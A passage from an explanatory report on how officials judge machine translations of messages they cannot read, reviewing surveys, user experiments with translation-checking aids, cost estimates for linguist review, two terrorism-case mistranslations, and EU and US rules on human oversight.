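| Used it to read or understand something | 45% | 56% |
| Used a chatbot such as ChatGPT | 10% | 52% |
| Workplace training had mentioned it | 11% | 42% |

The differences between the countries are partly due to who answered. The British participants belonged to a paid online panel, and most worked in health or social care. The Finnish researchers distributed their questionnaire through contacts and public email addresses, and stress that their sample is not representative. They also note that "mentioned" could mean anything from a full course to a passing remark.

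This confidence is weak evidence that the translations were right, because a police officer who cannot detect errors may be as satisfied with software that makes fluent mistakes as with accurate software. Respondents to the British survey most often needed translation between English and Polish, but most were native English speakers and few knew Polish.

Much of the confidence that the Finnish staff reported probably concerns languages they could read. Their most common use was translating from Finnish into English, which nearly all of them spoke. Few respondents knew Russian or Arabic, and only about 27 listed translating from Russian into Finnish and about 23 from Arabic into Finnish. İlkılıç and colleagues doubt that they can separate these users' answers from the rest, and are preparing a new survey of people who do not know one of the languages involved.

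In the British survey, about 32% of users had combined machine translation with help from someone who spoke the language. That person could catch a fluent error if they knew the language well and saw or heard the original. But Vieira's figures do not show whether users asked for a full check or, for example, only asked a colleague what an odd English sentence might mean.

The intelligence analysts were more cautious than the public servants. Fewer than half agreed that they felt safe relying on any single system in the study, or on the software they normally used, to get the right information. The two groups were asked different questions, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the analysts' work may also have taught them caution, because they pass documents to human translators and may sometimes learn that the software was wrong. A constable who reads a message in Google Translate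 and takes no further action does not get that chance to learn of an error.

### Translations that appear to contain a threat

Neither the museum visitors nor the analysts had to decide whether a message was a threat. The analysts' task was closer to this, since some of the comments were about terrorist organizations, but they were judging opinions and had no power to detain or refuse anyone.

It is hard to predict how a threatening translation would affect a reader's judgement. An officer might check "I'm going to kill the class today" more carefully than an ordinary sentence because an arrest could follow, or might act at once for fear of being blamed for ignoring a real threat. If the software mistranslates a threat as something harmless, the officer has no such reason to check the translation or act on it.

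Agencies could test this with messages from closed cases that linguists have already translated. Officers would read machine translations of four kinds of message and decide what to do about each.

| | Correct translation | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless message | "I'm going to skip class today" | "I'm going to kill the class today" |
| Threat | "Bring the gun" | "Bring the iron" |

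For each message, the researchers would record the officer's decision and whether the officer asked for a linguist. The top row would show how much suspicion translation errors create, and the bottom row how much they remove. Officers would also need to see the rest of the file, because a photo or an earlier conversation can change how believable a translation is.

Such a test would have trouble reproducing how rare errors may be in daily work. If one translation in 100 contained a critical error, an officer would have to read 1,000 messages to see about ten. Researchers can save time by including more errors, as Xiao and colleagues did, but officers who keep seeing bad translations may become more suspicious than they are at work. The test would then overstate how well they notice errors in daily work.

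## Tests of aids and safeguards for reviewers

Researchers have tested several kinds of software that help people judge a translation they cannot check themselves. In most of these experiments, participants were sending a message and could read the original but not the translation. An official judging a stranger's message can read the translation but not the original, so some of the best results do not apply. A linguist can check the message directly, although linguists also make mistakes.

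### The broadest comparison

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested four aids on 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little Spanish. Participants saw 20 pieces of COVID-19 guidance in English, each with a Spanish translation, and decided whether the translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the translations were unsafe to share. They decided first without help and then with one randomly assigned aid.

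| Aid | Correct decisions | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from both texts | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Every aid except highlighting led to significantly better decisions than having no aid, but even with the best one, participants got almost a quarter of their decisions wrong. They were generally better at recognizing good translations than bad ones. Only about 18 people tested each aid, and the translation errors were artificial.

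### Back-translation

Back-translation converts a translation back into the source language. A pharmacist who writes "Do not take this with alcohol" and gets back "Take this with alcohol" knows there is an error, but it may be in the second translation. The second translation can also hide an error in the first by reversing it.

The strongest evidence for back-translation comes from medicine. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They were shown 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient, once without help and once with either a back-translation or a software rating of the translation's quality.

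Back-translation exposed dangerous errors much better than the quality rating did. When Google mistranslated instructions for taking two antibiotics, 94% of physicians who saw a back-translation correctly rejected the Chinese version, compared with 53% of those who saw the quality rating. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

Back-translation did not significantly improve physicians' decisions overall, on a measure that rewards confident right answers and penalizes confident wrong ones. It helped more with bad translations, while the quality rating helped more with good ones. Back-translation may simply have made physicians more suspicious of all the translations.

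Back-translation can also make people more confident without improving the translation. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers used machine translation to write requests for web forms in Czech or Estonian. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 4.15 with back-translation and 3.61 with no aid, but the translations were not significantly better.

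An official reading a stranger's message gains little from back-translation. Suppose software has turned "Traé el fierro" (Bring the gun) into "Bring the iron". Translating the English back produces Spanish, which she can't read. If she translates that Spanish into English again, she will probably get "Bring the iron" a second time. This falsely appears to confirm the translation, because the software has worked from its own English rather than the original message. Ki and colleagues accept that back-translation would not suit people who can read only the translation.

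Software could compare the back-translated Spanish with the original message and warn the reviewer when the two differ. But accurate translations often come back in different words too, so many of the warnings would be false.

The participants in these experiments also had options that an official lacks. Those in the Czech and Estonian study could reword a request until the translation looked right, and a physician can ask a patient to repeat the instructions. An official cannot reword a message someone else wrote, and often cannot ask its author what it meant without revealing the investigation.

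### Quality estimation

Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human translation. It analyzes both the original and the translation, so it can work on incoming as well as outgoing messages.

The physicians saw one of three labels for each translation, based on a score between −1 and 1. Translations scoring above 0.101 were labeled consistent with the original, and those scoring below 0.072 were labeled as missing significant parts. The labels significantly improved the physicians' decisions overall but were much less reliable for the worst errors. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the 28 translations to carry a moderate to life-threatening risk. Only two of these nine received the lowest label, and two were labeled consistent with the original.

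A physician who trusted the labels would therefore have judged many ordinary sentences correctly but misjudged some that could hurt someone. Officials would face the same problem, because a translation can be correct except for a single wrong verb.

Errors may also become harder to find as translation software improves. Zouhar and colleagues tested their software for flagging badly translated words, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of those words it found with how many of its warnings were right. It scored 0.37 for Estonian but only 0.14 for their best Czech translation system, probably in part because that system made fewer errors.

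An agency could use low scores to choose extra messages for a linguist to check. It should not treat a high score as proof that a message is harmless or threatening, because the estimator and the translation system may both get the same dialect word wrong.

### Highlighted errors

Some quality estimation programs highlight the words they classify as wrong. Highlighting came last in the comparison of four aids, but that is weak evidence of how well it would work for officials, because the highlights were on the Spanish text, which the participants could not read. An official would see them on the English text.

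The experiment closest to an official's position is in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026). Its 45 participants received passages of French speech that Whisper had translated into English. For each sentence, they either accepted the translation or requested a professional one. A language model then used the resulting passage to answer a multiple-choice question. In 11 of the 16 passages, Whisper's errors made the model answer wrongly unless the participant requested a professional translation of the right sentence.

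Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, minus a deduction for each sentence they sent to the professional. They lost six points if they missed the sentence that mattered.

| What participants saw besides the English | Correct answers | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| A French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlighting led to the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people tended to request a new translation of anything highlighted. Han and colleagues see this as over-reliance and prefer the transcripts. But when an official is about to detain somebody, an unnecessary request to a linguist does far less harm than a missed error. The share of correct answers is then a better guide than the score, which supports using highlighting.

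But an agency would probably get worse highlights, because the software in this experiment worked from a correct English version of each passage, which an agency would not have. Highlighting for dialects is also at an early stage. For the error-finding task in AlexandriaX, El Mekki and colleagues could give teams only 1,125 training examples across five dialects, all translated from English.

Only 13 of the 45 participants had basic French, and this group was the most like officials. They got 60.9% of answers right with transcripts, 63.8% with no aid and 68.8% with highlights. Each figure comes from four or five people, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that a transcript helps only people who can read it.

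Practice did not help this group much either. As the task went on, people with better French became more precise about which sentences to replace, while those with basic French tended to request more translations than they needed. Participants in general learned to spot incomplete or unnatural English most easily. Neither practice nor a good sense of natural English is likely to reveal translation errors that read fluently.

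Highlighting may be more useful to linguists. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), bilingual readers checked English translations of Portuguese texts and found more negation errors when software highlighted the phrases that differed in meaning. A linguist with hundreds of messages to check could easily miss that a translation had left out a "not".

### Questions answered from both texts

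The most successful aid in the comparison, described in *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), checks a translation by using questions about the original. A language model lists the facts in the original, discards any that do not follow from it, and writes questions about the rest. It then answers each question twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation, and different answers suggest an error.

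For incoming messages, the software would have to work from the foreign text. Suppose a refugee wrote "Nunca les pagué" (I never paid them) and the translation is "I paid them." The official might see this:

| Question | Answer from the Spanish | Answer from the English |
|---|---|---|
| Did the writer pay the group? | No | Yes |

She could see the conflict without knowing Spanish. A difference like this is also more informative than a low score because it shows which fact is in dispute, so she can judge whether it matters to the case.

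The method finds only errors that the software can recognize. If the software also interprets "fierro" as iron, it will answer "iron" from both texts. It can also fail to generate the right question. In the experiment with the 73 participants, it produced fewer than three questions per example on average. Agencies could add fixed questions, such as who will be hurt, but nobody appears to have tested this on threats.

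Ki and colleagues also ran a simulation, without human participants, that accepted or rejected biomedical translations based on the software's score. These decisions matched those based on professional translators' error ratings 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a score based on back-translation alone. The software had difficulty detecting changes in intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". All of the translations were out of English, so the simulation did not test how well the method would work on Arabic or Tigrinya messages.

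### Explanations and second translations

A language model can also explain in ordinary prose what is wrong with a translation. Such explanations are easy to read and can cover things that a score cannot, such as a slang meaning, but these same qualities make them risky. In the comparison of aids, explanations led participants to change more right decisions to wrong ones than any other aid did, yet participants rated them just as helpful as back-translation and the question tables.

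An official who cannot read the language has no independent way to check a model's explanation of a translation. If the explanation interprets "la rompemos" as a reference to destroying something, confident-sounding details about Spanish grammar may make the mistranslation of the guitarist's note more convincing. It is safer for an official to call a linguist because of an explanation than to decide from it that no linguist is needed.

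A translation from a second system was the aid that helped intelligence analysts with Persian comments. It suits officials better than back-translation because it is made from the original message and is in a language they can read. It would probably reveal that "never" was lost from the refugee's message, but not slang that both systems mistranslate.

### What a linguist's check costs

An agency could require a linguist to read the original message before officials take any coercive step, such as an arrest, a search, a refusal or a strike.

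The New Zealand estimate for the homicide calls, $50,000 for 750 hours, is about $67 an hour. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, 109 looked threatening in translation. If a linguist spent ten minutes on each, including the messages around it, the work would take about 18 hours and cost about $1,200. Reading all 100,000 at the same pace would take almost 17,000 hours and cost $1.1 million. An agency that cannot afford to have every message translated can therefore still afford to have a linguist check the ones that look threatening before it acts on them. The cost would be higher for languages with few qualified linguists.

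Checking a translation can be quicker than producing a full one. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), bilingual annotators judged whether a translation preserved the important meaning, answering yes, no or unsure. When they answered no, they marked the shortest wrong stretch in each text. An agency could use a similar form, provided that officials responded to an "unsure" answer by seeking a second opinion rather than making an arrest.

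Finding someone who reads the language often takes little time. Israeli police apparently found an Arabic reader within hours of the "good morning" arrest, and could have looked for one beforehand. For Mauritanian Arabic or Tigrinya, the search might take days. If the danger seems immediate, officials can take precautions that do little harm if the translation is wrong. Police who read "Tomorrow we smash it up at the stadium" could put extra guards at the concert, rather than arrest the guitarist, while they looked for someone who knows Argentine slang.

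Like New Zealand's checks on evidence, this rule protects people from false alarms but does little to find missed threats.

### When a linguist gets it wrong

In August 2004, US authorities were holding Yassin Aref, an imam in Albany, New York, after a sting involving a fake plot to buy a missile. The indictment cited a notebook from an alleged terrorist camp in Iraq. According to CBS News, an entry in Arabic script supposedly called Aref "commander" and gave his former address and phone number.

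A judge cited this evidence when he ordered Aref and a co-defendant held without bail. FBI translators then examined a copy of the original entry and concluded that the word was Kurdish and meant "brother". The Defense Department had supplied the earlier translation, according to The New York Sun's *Mistranslation in Terror Case Brings a Review*. The judge agreed to reconsider bail, although the prosecutor said the error did not bear directly on the charges.

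Transblawg's *Translation problem in connection with terrorism charges* (2004) reports that a representative of Iraq's Kurdistan Regional Government did not see how anyone could have translated the word as "commander". He identified it as "kak", a common honorific that can mean "brother" or "mister".

It is unclear who produced the first translation, but in those years it was probably a person rather than a machine. Some Kurdish is written in Arabic letters, so someone who knows only Arabic can recognize the letters without understanding the word. A rule that requires "a linguist" should therefore specify one who knows the language of the message, and preferably its dialect. The FBI's check caught the mistake, but only after the judge had relied on it.

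In the second case, Italian police arrested Rabei Osman in Milan in June 2004, three months after bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed 191 people. Italian prosecutors relied on recorded Arabic conversations. In their translation, he told an associate "I'm the thread to Madrid; it's my work", according to Daily News Egypt's *Alleged mastermind behind 2004 Madrid attacks denies claim*. Osman, who had an obvious interest in disputing the translations, told the Spanish court that they were "80 percent faulty".

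Spanish translators supported part of his complaint. In May 2007, court translators testified that the transcripts contained "serious mistakes", according to Expatica's *‘Mistakes’ made in Madrid bomb trial evidence* (2007). openDemocracy's *lost in translation* reports that the testimony came from two official translators, who said some phrases had been misinterpreted in the Italian version. In two sets of Spanish translations, his remarks were more nuanced and did not amount to a confession, according to The New York Sun's *Alleged Mastermind Acquitted in Madrid Attack*.

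The translation dispute was only one reason the court acquitted Osman. The court cleared him of mass murder for lack of evidence, and of belonging to a terrorist group because an Italian court had already convicted him of that offence, according to Fox News' *spanish prosecutors to appeal acquittal of lead madrid bombing suspect*. Spain's Supreme Court later rejected the prosecution's appeal, again citing the Italian conviction, as The Irish Times' *Supreme court clears four accused in Madrid bombings* reported. The dispute shows that qualified people can disagree about whether a recording contains a confession, but it does not prove that the Spanish translators were right about every phrase.

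Both disputes came to light because someone went back to the original message or recording. Agencies can make this easier by keeping the original and giving the accused and a defence translator access to it. They can also ask a second linguist to translate it without seeing the first translation.

A second check would add little work because, in the 100,000-message example, the first linguist leaves only about 14 suspected threats, of which 63% are real. If a second linguist is equally accurate and makes independent errors, about 97% of the messages still flagged after the second check would be real threats. The second linguist would wrongly dismiss about 0.4 real threats on average. The benefit would be smaller if both linguists misunderstood the same slang.

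Both cases became public through high-profile prosecutions, and neither gives an error rate, so they do not show whether linguists make more or fewer critical errors than software. *LQM* (2026) found that names were the largest group of errors when software translated Arabic dialects into English, at 13.5%. Another 2.5% involved forms of address, the same kind of word as "kak", and a further 2.5% involved what the speaker was doing with the words, which could include making a request or a promise.

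A fair comparison would give the same dialect messages to linguists and to software, and have independent speakers of each dialect count the critical errors without knowing who or what produced each translation. No such comparison on messages like those officials review appears to have been published. Until one is, the main argument for using linguists, who also make mistakes, is that a person who knows the language can return to the source text, consider the context and explain a doubtful word.

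### What the rules require

None of the main rules explicitly requires a reviewer to know the language of the message.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, avoid over-trusting them, interpret their output correctly and override it. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not explicitly require someone overseeing translations from Pashto to know Pashto, but a lawyer could argue that the competence requirement implies it.

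The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems may not apply to a translation tool. The high-risk list includes software that helps authorities evaluate evidence or examine visa and asylum applications. But the Act exempts many systems that only do preparatory work, and its introductory text gives the translation of initial documents as an example. This example makes sense only if the translation has little influence on the later assessment, which is doubtful when the official can read no other version. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and the Act excludes purely military and national security uses. The EU has also postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027.

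The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets rules for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Officials can grant waivers, and the memorandum excludes national security systems.

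These duties could help because testing could reveal that a tool mistranslates Moroccan Arabic, and an appeal could let an applicant correct a mistranslated post. But the required training need not cover the language being translated, and an agency might argue that a translation is only one item in a file, not a principal basis for the decision. The Justice Department does, however, list the FBI's AI translation as high-impact in its inventory.

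The Kansas ruling, *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), concerned a state trooper's request to search a car, not a message that police had to interpret. Google Translate turned "Can I search the car?" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The judge found that the driver had not validly consented. The judge also rejected the argument that the trooper's good faith made the evidence admissible, because relying on Google Translate for consent was not reasonable in those circumstances.

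Back-translation might have helped here, since the trooper was the sender and could have reworded a question that came back odd. The ruling does not require officers to know Spanish, and an interpreter would have solved the problem. It is a trial court's decision about consent to a search, so it does not bind other courts or settle when police may act on a machine-translated message.

Some agencies' own rules are stricter than any of these, such as the Israeli military's rule on translated calls and the New Zealand police's rule on evidence in the homicide case. These rules require someone who knows the language to check the software's translation before it can lead to the most serious consequences, but each agency decides how thorough the check is and whether outsiders can confirm that it took place.
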